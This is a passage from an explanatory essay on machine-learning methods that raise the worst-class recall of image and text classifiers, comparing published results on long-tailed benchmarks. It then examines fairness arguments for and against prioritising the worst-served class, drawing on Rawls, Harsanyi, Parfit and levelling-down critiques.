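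These are single runs, and with 500 test images per class, a recall of about 70% varies by two points through chance. But Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) averaged repeated runs in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* and found much the same. On CIFAR-10-LT, the lowest recall was 57.3% with ordinary training, 68.5% with the frequency-based adjustment and 74.8% with the loop. Here the loop also had slightly higher mean recall than the frequency-based adjustment. Group DRO, an earlier method that reweights groups in a similar way but without the offsets, had a lowest recall of 59.9%.

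Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on the full, balanced CIFAR-10, where adjusting for class frequency has no effect. The loop raised the lowest recall from 86.5% to 90.1%, while mean recall fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. It can therefore also help classes that are hard to classify but not rare.

### Adjusting the scores after training

The first two rows of the 2021 table come from networks that made no use of the held-out images to set their offsets. A fairer rival trains a network in the ordinary way and then uses those images to choose one factor per class:

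$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y \; G_{yy}\,p_y(x) .$$

A simple search over possible factors is enough for two or three classes. Ten classes have nine free factors, and trying ten values for each would mean testing a billion combinations, so larger problems need an optimiser. The multiplier update from the loop would also work, with a recount of the recalls replacing the training steps.

On CIFAR-10-LT, Narasimhan and Menon found almost no difference between this method and the full loop. Adjusting afterwards gave a lowest recall of 72.2% and a mean of 77.1%, against 72.1% and 77.3% for the loop. The two methods also did equally well on CIFAR-100-LT, measured by the smaller of head and tail recall. Most of the improvement on these two objectives therefore comes from choosing the offsets by held-out recall, whether or not the network trains with them.

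Training did help when there were many separate classes to protect. When Narasimhan and Menon targeted all 100 classes of CIFAR-100-LT, the loop reached a mean recall of 34.2% and a lowest recall of 12%, compared with 28.6% and 9% for adjusting afterwards. In Wang and colleagues' repeated runs on the same dataset, the lowest recalls were nearly equal, at 10.0% and 10.3%, but mean recall was 29.9% after adjustment and 44.3% with the loop. Training can change the features, whereas applying factors to fixed scores can only trade one class against another. Fitting 100 factors to 50 images per class also risks overfitting. Even with ten classes, adjusting the loop's network a second time lowered its worst recall from 72.1% to 70.8%, and Narasimhan and Menon attribute losses of this kind to overfitting to the held-out images.

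For a problem with ten classes, it makes sense to try the adjustment first, because it needs no retraining and the designer can change the factors later if priorities change.

### When rare examples are scarce

Choi and Seo object that large balanced held-out sets are rarely available. They split the imbalanced training set in two, train the network on one part and update the multipliers on the other. Once the multipliers settle, they fine-tune the network on the whole set.

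A rare class may then have very few images for measuring recall. With 16 images and a true recall of 50%, the measured recall has a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Exponentiated gradient passes that error on to the multipliers, and because every round reuses the same images, the error doesn't average out. Choi and Seo therefore use only the identity of the M classes with the lowest measured recall, and ignore how low each recall is. Their update, linear ascent, is

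$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(\lambda^{\text{worst}}-\lambda) ,$$

where $\lambda^{\text{worst}}$ gives 1/M to each of those classes and zero to the rest. In the two-class example, with M = 1 and α = 0.1, the multipliers go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.55). They would do the same if the recalls were 0.90 and 0.89.

To test the idea, Choi and Seo took the recalls of a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with five large and five small classes. The small classes had recalls of 4%, 11%, 14%, 25% and 33%. With 16 images per class and M = 3, the true worst class was missing from the three chosen classes less than 1% of the time. This is an easy case, because the worst class is 21 points below the fourth-worst. As training evens out the recalls, the worst class becomes harder to identify, but picking the wrong one also matters less.

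They also prove that the update converges, but only to within $2\sqrt2\,K^{1.5}\alpha$ of the best achievable error rate. For ten classes this gap is about 89α, so the guarantee is uninformative unless α is below roughly 0.011.

On the same dataset, frequency-based adjustment raised mean recall from 56.8% to 72.2%. Recall averaged 60.9% across the five small classes, but the worst class still had only 41.7%. Choi and Seo hope to raise this worst-class recall, and they report that their full method achieves higher worst-class accuracy than earlier minimax and long-tailed methods.

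Unlabelled images can also help make up for the shortage. In FixMatch, a widely used method for learning from them, the network labels an unlabelled image. If the network is confident enough, that label becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy of the image. This works well on average, but a network biased towards common classes produces biased labels and then trains on them. CSST, the method of Rangwani and colleagues, applies the gain matrix to the loss on both labelled and unlabelled images.

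They compared these results on CIFAR-10-LT, using the same labelled images for every method:

| Method | Unlabelled images | Mean recall | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | no | 52% | 26% |
| Loop with logit-adjusted loss | no | 64% | 57% |
| FixMatch | yes | 78% | 48% |
| CSST | yes | 76% | 72% |

FixMatch has a much higher mean than the loop but a lower lowest recall. CSST's mean is two points below FixMatch's, but its lowest recall is 24 points higher.

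The method also works on text. One test used film reviews, labelled positive or negative, with an imbalance ratio of 100. Ordinary training and a standard method for unlabelled text both had a mean recall of 50% and a lowest recall of zero, which means they gave every review the same label. CSST had a mean recall of 77% and a lowest recall of 75%. Rangwani and colleagues assume that the unlabelled data have roughly the same class mix as the labelled data, which may be hard to check without labels. They still update the multipliers on a balanced held-out set.

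### Starting from a finished network

Both CSST and the original loop train a new network for each objective. Du and Wu start from a network that someone has already trained, freeze its features and retrain the last layer with a loss based on the geometric mean of the recalls:

$$-\frac1K\sum_{i}\log\bar p_i ,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer on the images of class i in a batch. Minimising the loss maximises the geometric mean of these averages, which stand in for the recalls because recall itself has no useful gradient.

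Ordinary cross-entropy takes the logarithm of each image's probability for the correct class and then averages, whereas Du and Wu average the probabilities within each class before taking the logarithm. If a class has two images, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 for the correct answer, its mean cross-entropy is 3.51, almost all of it from the second image, while its term in the new loss is 0.80. A single badly misclassified image therefore has far less influence on the loss for its class.

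They also offer an optional last step, which averages the probabilities from the old and new last layers. Each cell gives mean recall followed by lowest recall:

| Dataset | Starting network | Before | After retraining | With both last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | PaCo | 51.2% / 5% | 50.5% / 9% | 49.8% / 15% |
| ImageNet-LT | PaCo | 58.5% / 0% | 55.6% / 2% | 57.2% / 2% |
| Places-LT | MiSLAS | 40.5% / 3% | 39.9% / 5% | 40.4% / 5% |

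Using both last layers lowers mean recall by at most 1.4 points. The gains in lowest recall on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT are small, and the 2% on ImageNet-LT is one test photograph out of 50. The 15% on CIFAR-100-LT is more impressive, but it depends on two settings that control how confident each last layer is. Across the seven combinations of these settings that Du and Wu report, the lowest recall ranges from 5% to 15%.

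Much of the method's benefit comes from correcting the probabilities for class size. Retraining the last layer of a plain cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100-LT raised the lowest recall from zero to 4% with corrected cross-entropy and to 6% with the method's own loss. Without the correction, the method's loss left the lowest recall at zero. The method needs no held-out images, so it is easy to try. However, it uses training images to measure how well the network does on each class, so a class may get too little emphasis if the network has memorised its training images but can't recognise new ones.

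SelMix, from Ramasubramanian and colleagues, also fine-tunes a trained network, but it chooses training examples by their estimated effect on a chosen objective. It blends the features of two images and keeps the label of the first. If most of the blend is bittern and the rest heron, training on it as "bittern" pushes the boundary towards the herons. For every ordered pair of classes, SelMix uses held-out images to estimate how much a small training step on such blends would raise the objective. It then draws the most helpful pairs most often, trains for a few steps and estimates again. SelMix adapts ordinary mixup, which picks the images to blend at random, regardless of class.

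Ramasubramanian and colleagues applied SelMix to a version of FixMatch with logit adjustment on CIFAR-10-LT with extra unlabelled images. SelMix raised mean recall from 79.7% to 85.4% and lowest recall from 55.9% to 79.1%. In the same comparison, CSST reached a mean recall of 81.1% and a lowest recall of 71.7%. On a long-tailed set of 100 ImageNet classes, SelMix raised the lowest recall from 6% to 24% and the mean by almost four points.

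SelMix also works without unlabelled images. Applied after the first training stage of MiSLAS on the full ImageNet-LT, it brought the smaller of head and tail recall to 45.1%, compared with 29.7% for MiSLAS's own second stage. Mean recall was about the same, at 52.8% and 52.4%. None of these results show a drop in mean recall, but SelMix fine-tunes separately for each objective, so the best mean recall and the best lowest recall may come from different networks.

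### Blending the mean with the minimum

Wang and colleagues studied worst-class recall in distillation, where a student network learns from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to the training images. They trained each network for average loss, average loss with equal class weights, or the worst class using the loop, and tried all nine combinations on long-tailed data.

Training both the teacher and the student for the worst class rarely gave the best results. On CIFAR-10-LT, a worst-class student reached a lowest recall of 75.6% with an equal-weights teacher but only 69.2% with a worst-class teacher, even though the worst-class teacher itself had the higher lowest recall. The paper's explanation is that a student can rescale each class for itself. A teacher that doubles every true probability for "cat" and halves every one for "panda" may never predict "panda", but it still ranks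 images correctly by how panda-like they are, and the student can undo the scaling. A teacher that ranks the images wrongly is much harder to correct.

They also trained both networks on a blend of two losses, with a share 1 − α for the equally weighted average and α for the worst class. The best multipliers for the blend have the form $(1-\alpha)/K+\alpha\lambda'_i$, where the $\lambda'_i$ sum to one. No class can then lose all its weight, as it can under the pure worst-class objective. On CIFAR-100-LT, the students had these results:

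| Student | Mean recall | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Equal class weights | 50.4% | 4.4% |
| Worst class only | 30.8% | 12.3% |
| Blend, for teacher and student | 43.9% | 14.5% |

The blend beats the pure worst-class student on both measures, with a mean 13 points higher. This is probably partly because recalls estimated from 50 held-out images per class are noisy, and the blend limits how far that noise can distort the multipliers. But the blend's teacher also trained on a blend, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the student's loss.

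The pure worst-class student sometimes does better on the worst class than the blend. On the balanced version of TinyImageNet, its lowest recall was 16.3%, compared with 9.5% for the blend, but its mean was ten points lower. Wang and colleagues chose the blend that maximised lowest recall on held-out data, considering only settings whose mean was about as high as in ordinary distillation. A user who cared more about the worst class could choose a larger α.

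### Penalising the pattern of errors

Zhu and colleagues add a penalty on confusion to ordinary cross-entropy instead of using multipliers. The penalty is the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Column j of the matrix lists the share of class j that the network assigns to each wrong class, scaled by $1/\sqrt{\pi_j+r_0}$, the weight in their worst-class error.

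Suppose a classifier gets every example of four classes wrong and makes no other errors. Before any scaling, the spectral norm is 2 if it assigns all four to the same fifth class, and 1 if it assigns each to a different class. The lowest recall is zero in both cases, so the penalty measures something other than the worst-case objective. The penalty is largest when errors go to the same few classes, as they do when a network labels rare animals as common ones.

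Error counts give no gradient, so the method replaces them with smooth scores. It also averages the matrix over recent batches, since a single batch contains few classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell by 1.7 points without the averaging and by 3.1 without the class weights.

Zhu and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that bounds the error of every class, but the bound requires the smallest class to have more than 8K training examples, where K is the number of classes. For CIFAR-100-LT the smallest class would need more than 800 examples, and it has five. The theorem may have led them to the method, but it gives no guarantee on the benchmarks where they tested the method.

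The experimental results are better than the theory. On ImageNet-LT, worst-class accuracy was 18%, compared with at most 10% for the eight earlier methods, including Du and Wu's. On CIFAR-100-LT it was 14%, compared with at most 8%. Adding ConCutMix, a technique that pastes parts of one training image into another, raised these figures to 22% and 18%. ImageNet-LT has 50 test images per class, so the difference between 10% and 18% is four images, though the improvement appears on both datasets. The ImageNet-LT figures are not comparable with those in Du and Wu's own paper, which used different training images and a different network.

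Part of the gain came from sacrificing recall on common classes. Compared with LOS, the most accurate earlier method on ImageNet-LT, head recall fell from 70.8% to 67.0%, while tail recall rose from 32.7% to 35.8% and overall accuracy from 56.2% to 57.5%. With ConCutMix, head recall recovered to 69.6% and overall accuracy reached 60.1%.

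## Fairness arguments for and against putting the worst class first

Most methods that raise the lowest recall worsen performance on other classes, and the minimax rule for skin lesions lowered accuracy by 24 points. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on which people gain and which lose, so a moral argument for putting the worst class first has to begin by connecting classes of photographs to people.

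### Classes and people

A class is a label that the classifier has to predict. A demographic group is a set of people, such as women or patients over 65, whose members may turn up in every class. Suppose that a clinic tests a classifier for three skin conditions on 300 patients, with these invented results:

| Class | Correct, lighter skin | Correct, darker skin | Recall for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
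| Benign mole | 77 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 80% |
| Eczema | 76 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Melanoma | 78 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| All patients | 231 of 270 (85.6%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 80% |

The three classes have equal recall, but the classifier misclassifies 70% of the patients with darker skin. Conversely, a classifier that missed every melanoma would fail that class completely while treating both skin-tone groups alike.

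Dividing the patients by class and group together exposes both failures. The lowest accuracy among the six cells is 20%, for melanoma in patients with darker skin. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) makes the same kind of division for a network that predicts from intensive-care notes whether a patient will die. It forms eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome, including outcome because ordinary training gave poor predictions for patients who died. A network trained for average loss was right about 89.5% of all patients but only 19.0% of those in the worst group. Training for the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% and lowered overall accuracy to 76.2%.

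*OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit paper, notes that methods for minimax fairness form their groups this way, by crossing demographic groups with the labels. The drawback is that the groups get small. The 20% for melanoma above is two people out of ten. The error bound in *Minimax Group Fairness* depends mostly on the size of the smallest group.

A class stands for people when each example belongs to one person, that person suffers if the label is wrong, and other people benefit from the gains on other classes. Patients with a rare disease meet all three conditions. A birdwatcher who photographs both sparrows and bitterns gets the losses and the gains herself, so a classifier that does worse on bitterns and better on sparrows may suit her, depending on her preferences. Many classes fall in between. For example, wrong occupation codes on job advertisements distort the statistics for a trade,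 which may eventually hurt the people in it.

Martinez and colleagues also treated diagnoses themselves as groups, using about 10,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. They measured the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so that 0 is perfect and 2 means full confidence in a wrong diagnosis. With ordinary training, the worst diagnosis scored 1.38, which is worse than the 0.86 it would have scored if every diagnosis were always given the same probability. Training for the worst diagnosis brought its score down to 0.56, but the average over all images worsened from 0.31 to 0.49.

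### If every class matters equally

Du and Wu hold that in real applications "all categories are equally important and no one should be left behind". They offer no further argument for this statement, which contains two separate claims: that no class matters more than another, and that a designer may not give up on one class for the sake of the rest.

Equal importance by itself supports mean recall, which gives every class the same weight. The worst-case objective weights classes unequally, and in the captive-bird example it gives half of the total weight to one class out of ten. The argument for it therefore depends on the words about leaving no one behind, which are ambiguous. They might mean that every class is owed a decent minimum, which supports a recall floor. Only a much stronger reading, that the class at the bottom always comes first, supports maximizing the lowest recall. The words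 can't mean that no class may lose recall, because Du and Wu's method, applied to a plain cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10-LT, lowered recall on the five largest classes while raising it on the five smallest.

There is a further difficulty, which is that somebody drew up the list of classes. Suppose that a skin classifier sorts patients into "benign" and "malignant", and that the malignant cases comprise 90 melanomas and 10 Merkel cell carcinomas, a rarer skin cancer. Two classifiers have these recalls, and both label every cancer they miss as benign:

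| | Benign | Malignant | Melanoma | Merkel cell | Lowest, two classes | Lowest, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 75% | 80% | 86.7% | 20% | 75% | 20% |
| Classifier B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A is better with two classes but B is better with three, although no patient's result has changed. This assumes that both classifiers can tell the two cancers apart once they have detected them. Accuracy is the same under either list, but A's mean recall drops from 77.5% with two classes to 60.6% with three, so the problem affects any measure that weights classes and ignores their size.

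The wildlife pictures show how much worst-class recall can depend on how the classes are defined. Recall on wild turkeys was zero, but the classifier labelled 193 of the 427 turkeys "unidentified bird". Merging the two classes would make those 193 labels correct and raise recall on turkeys to at least 45%. A developer under pressure to report a higher minimum could make this change in an afternoon.

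The obvious reply is to define the classes by what people will do with the labels. If both cancers lead to the same referral, they should be one class for fairness purposes, and if the treatments differ, they should be two. I think this is right, but it gives up the premise that the classes themselves matter. Fairness then depends on the consequence of each error, and the classes are only a way of keeping track of those consequences.

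### The claim of the worst-off

A more ambitious argument treats the worst-served class as the least advantaged members of a small society:

1. A classifier hands out something valuable, namely correct labels.
2. The people in the class with the lowest recall are the worst off, through no choice of their own.
3. Larger benefits to other people cannot make up for their loss.
4. So the designer should make the lowest recall as high as possible.

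The third step goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) denied that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. His difference principle permits inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls defends it with a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, and without assigning probabilities to the positions they might hold, so they protect themselves against ending up at the bottom.

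The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), replied that such a rule leads to absurd decisions. In his best-known example, someone with a dull job in New York gets a much better offer in Chicago but would have to fly there. Maximin requires her to stay because the plane might crash, however small the risk. As a moral rule it has the same flaw, because the slightest gain for the worst-off person justifies any loss to everyone else. In a mild case from the skin-lesion experiment, training for the worst diagnosis improved that diagnosis's Brier score by 0.08 compared with sampling all diagnoses equally, but worsened the average over all images by the same amount. The worst-case objective would have favoured the change even if the average had worsened by ten times as much.

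Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises average well-being. Someone with an equal chance of being any patient would pick the classifier with the highest accuracy, as long as all errors are equally bad. Someone with an equal chance of landing in any class would maximise mean recall across classes, and someone who refused to use probabilities would maximise the lowest class recall.

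The training set supplies the class frequencies, but a designer who follows Rawls would ignore them. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than technical points of decision theory. Rawls leaves probabilities out to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between persons, while Harsanyi uses equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality. If Moehler is right, pointing to the known frequencies doesn't refute Rawls, but the designer needs a moral reason for ignoring them and can't claim not to know them.

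A patient with an unexplained rash doesn't know which disease she has. As far as she knows, she is equally likely to be any of the patients with that rash, so before the diagnosis she may well prefer the rule that is most likely to be right about her. This reasoning doesn't apply to everyone. People with African ancestry have a much higher risk of sickle-cell disease than most Europeans, and they know it, so a classifier that performs poorly on the disease puts the risk mainly on them. The case for putting the rare class first is strongest when an identifiable group of people is much more likely to belong to it.

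Low recall is also weak evidence that the people in a class are the worst off. Rawls meant his principle for the main institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives, and we can learn little about anyone's life from a low recall. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off now, and people with more urgent needs. The people in the class with the lowest recall might belong to none of these groups, for example if the class is a harmless nail disorder.

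Parfit's own proposal, the Priority View, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". This priority depends on how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares it to breathing at high altitude, which is hard because of the height and would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Unlike maximin, the view allows a large enough benefit to better-off people to outweigh a small one to the worse off.

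Take 1,000 patients, 990 with a common disease and 10 with a rare one. One classifier has a recall of 90% on the common disease and 20% on the rare one, and another has 70% and 50%. Switching to the second gives three more patients with the rare disease a correct diagnosis and costs 198 patients with the common disease theirs. Maximin requires the switch. On the Priority View it is right only if each of those three diagnoses matters at least 66 times as much as each of the 198. That is believable if the rare disease kills and the common one clears up by itself, and hard to believe if both are equally serious. Parfit gives no formula for the amount of priority and leaves it to judgement. (Concave averages such as the geometric mean have a similar shape, but they apply it to recall, which is not a measure of how well off anyone is.)

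### Losses that help no one

Parfit introduced the Priority View partly to escape what he calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one way, even though it does nothing for the blind. Some egalitarians accept this, including Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes. Temkin thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, but adds that equality is not all that matters.

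Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, find the same problem in software. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients. Its designer can raise that recall by moving the least certain "low risk" Black patients to "high risk", though this also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the designer can close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but then more white patients go undiagnosed and no Black patient benefits. Methods that enforce equal recall tend to do both, because relabelling uncertain cases in both groups equalises recall with the least loss of accuracy.

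The main advantage of the worst-case objective over equal recall is that it gives no reward for lowering anyone's recall. *Minimax Group Fairness* compares the two aims on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida, where the task is to predict who will be arrested again. Minimising the highest error rate across groups defined by race and sex left that rate at about 32.5%, with other groups as low as 29.5%. Forcing the error rates to be equal raised them to between 38% and 39% for every group, including the one that equality was supposed to help. These results were measured on the training data.

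But the minimum doesn't penalise waste either. In the earlier example with two identical species, sparrow recall could fall from 100% to 50% without affecting the score. Martinez and colleagues close this gap with a condition from economics, Pareto efficiency. In terms of recall, a classifier h is efficient if there is no available classifier h′ with

$$r_i[h'] \ge r_i[h]\ \text{ for every class } i,\quad\text{and}\quad r_j[h'] > r_j[h]\ \text{ for some class } j .$$

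They consider only efficient classifiers, choose the one whose worst group does best, and describe the result as doing no unnecessary harm. Lexicographic maximin has the same effect. When they adjusted their intensive-care network to equalise accuracy across the eight groups, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but overall accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4% and the worst group's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.0%.

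Equality and efficiency need not conflict. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) bases a training method on the fact that an efficient model with equal losses is also the best for the worst-off objective. If every class has 70% recall, a classifier with a higher minimum recall would exceed 70% on every class, so the original could not have been efficient.

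The Pareto condition rules out losses that help no one, but a gain of a tenth of a point for the worst class is enough to make a loss of 50 points elsewhere "necessary", so the condition does not answer Harsanyi's objection. It also concerns the best available classifiers, which training may not find. For example, Wang and colleagues' worst-class student on CIFAR-100-LT did worse than the blended one on both the mean and the minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by lowering average recall for every group.

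Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rate constraints, which are floors, like those described earlier, for groups of people. Using census data about income, they gradually raised the required share of positive decisions. The lower group's share rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. This reduced accuracy but did not lower either group's share.

They accept that levelling down can serve a purpose. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, an ugly case of levelling down that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971. But when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A hospital could similarly withhold a classifier that works only for common diseases, to press its supplier for a better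 one. That would be a temporary tactic, and it doesn't justify training and using a worse classifier.

### Counting each person once

Accuracy can also be defended as fair, because it gives each person equal weight if every example is a different person. The worst-case objective weights people unequally. In the example with one score per item, a correct label for someone in the tail class has 198 times the weight of a correct label for someone in the head class, and a person in the head class could reasonably ask for a justification.

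Suppose the items are 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. Moving from the most accurate threshold to the one that maximizes worst-class recall raises the number of mislabeled people from about 80 to about 2,525. Recall describes a person's chance of a correct label before the result comes in, but belonging to a class with high recall doesn't help someone who has already been mislabeled.

One reply is that chances matter too. Parfit notes that when a good can't be divided, fairness may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of it. Equal recalls look like such a lottery, because the ill and the healthy have the same chance of a correct label. The comparison is incomplete, because an ordinary lottery has a fixed number of prizes, while equalising the chances here leaves far fewer correct labels.

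A better reply is that accuracy counts examples, which may not represent the people the classifier will serve. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention that Black patients' health records can be less accessible or of lower quality. If a disease is rare in the data because the people who have it seldom see a doctor, weighting by class frequency gives the disease too little weight. The remedy is to estimate class frequencies in the population served and weight by those, which supports using a more representative average accuracy rather than worst-case recall.

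Accuracy also weights every error equally, but a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary test.

### Harm and explicit costs

The argument from harm is that rare classes deserve extra weight because errors on them do more damage than errors on common ones, and a designer should keep the damage low.

The factual premise holds only in some cases. A missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, but rare conditions can be harmless and common ones deadly. The harm from a given type of error also depends on the application. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a false match in police face recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, while in a system that checks compliance with visa conditions, the dangerous error is a failure to match.

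Even where the premise holds, it supports weighting errors by their cost, and the minimum contains no information about costs. The gain matrix does. For a general matrix G, Narasimhan and Menon give the best rule as

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_y \sum_i G_{iy}\,p(i\mid x),$$

which picks the label with the highest expected reward. If missing an ill person is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to flag anyone whose probability of being ill exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the one-score example that puts the threshold at 2.14. The table gives the total harm per 10,000 people, counted in false alarms and rounded to the nearest ten:

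| Threshold | Ill people found | False alarms | Harm if a miss counts 20 | Harm if a miss counts 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 (highest accuracy) | 25 | 4 | 1,490 | 14,910 |
| 2.14 (best for a cost of 20) | 47 | 159 | 1,220 | 10,730 |
| 1.24 (highest mean recall) | 65 | 1,069 | 1,770 | 8,100 |
| 0.67 (highest lowest recall) | 75 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 7,550 |

If a miss counts as 20 false alarms, the threshold that maximizes worst-class recall does about twice as much harm as the one that maximizes accuracy. If a miss counts as 200, it does the least harm of the four thresholds, because it implicitly treats a miss as 198 false alarms. A doctor who thinks that ratio is right for a particular cancer has a good reason to use this threshold, but the reason is specific to that cancer.

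Nobody can say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, which is a common objection to weighting errors explicitly. But any threshold implies a number, and writing it down at least lets patients and doctors dispute it. A subtler objection, again from Rawls, is that adding up harms allows many small benefits to outweigh a disaster for a few people. Anyone persuaded by this can combine the error weights with a minimum recall for the serious diseases.

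Raising recall on the rare class can also harm people outside it. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that false alarms in breast screening have led to unnecessary treatment, including surgery. With only two classes, false alarms show up in the minimum recall as lower recall on the healthy, but with more classes they may not. If recall is 40% on the disease with the lowest recall and 98% on 9,900 healthy people, recall on the healthy can fall to 90%, sending 792 more of them for tests, without changing the minimum.

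Minimizing false alarms alone is no better as an objective. *Minimax Group Fairness* observes that a classifier that never flags anyone has a false-alarm rate of zero in every group, so it is more useful to ask how much overall error this protection adds. On COMPAS, where a false alarm can mean a mistaken prison term, eliminating false alarms gave an overall error rate of 44%. Allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 5% in each group reduced the overall error rate to 39%.

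### Prudence about the class mix

The last argument is that a prudent designer should maximise the lowest recall because the class mix in use is uncertain. It may differ from the mix in training, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely each possible mix is. Whatever the mix, a classifier's accuracy is at least its lowest recall.

This argument applies equally well to tasks that don't involve people. It becomes an argument about fairness when a neglected class represents people and becomes more common, because the designer's wrong guess about class frequencies then harms them. During an outbreak, for example, a classifier tuned to last year's frequencies misclassifies more patients every week.

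The premise about probabilities is usually too strong, since a hospital can rule out the most extreme class mixes. If it monitors its patients, it can also adjust the threshold when the mix changes. A guarantee fixed in advance is most useful where nobody will monitor the mix, for instance in a device sold to clinics that can't confirm its diagnoses.

Guaranteeing accuracy is also different from limiting harm. Suppose again that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the class mix could be anything. In the one-score example, the rule that minimizes worst-case harm then flags about 84% of healthy people so that it misses only about 4% of the ill, which hardly anyone would call prudent. If the hospital can be sure the disease will at most double, from 1% to 2% of patients, the rule chosen the same way flags about 4% of healthy people and finds 55% of the ill.
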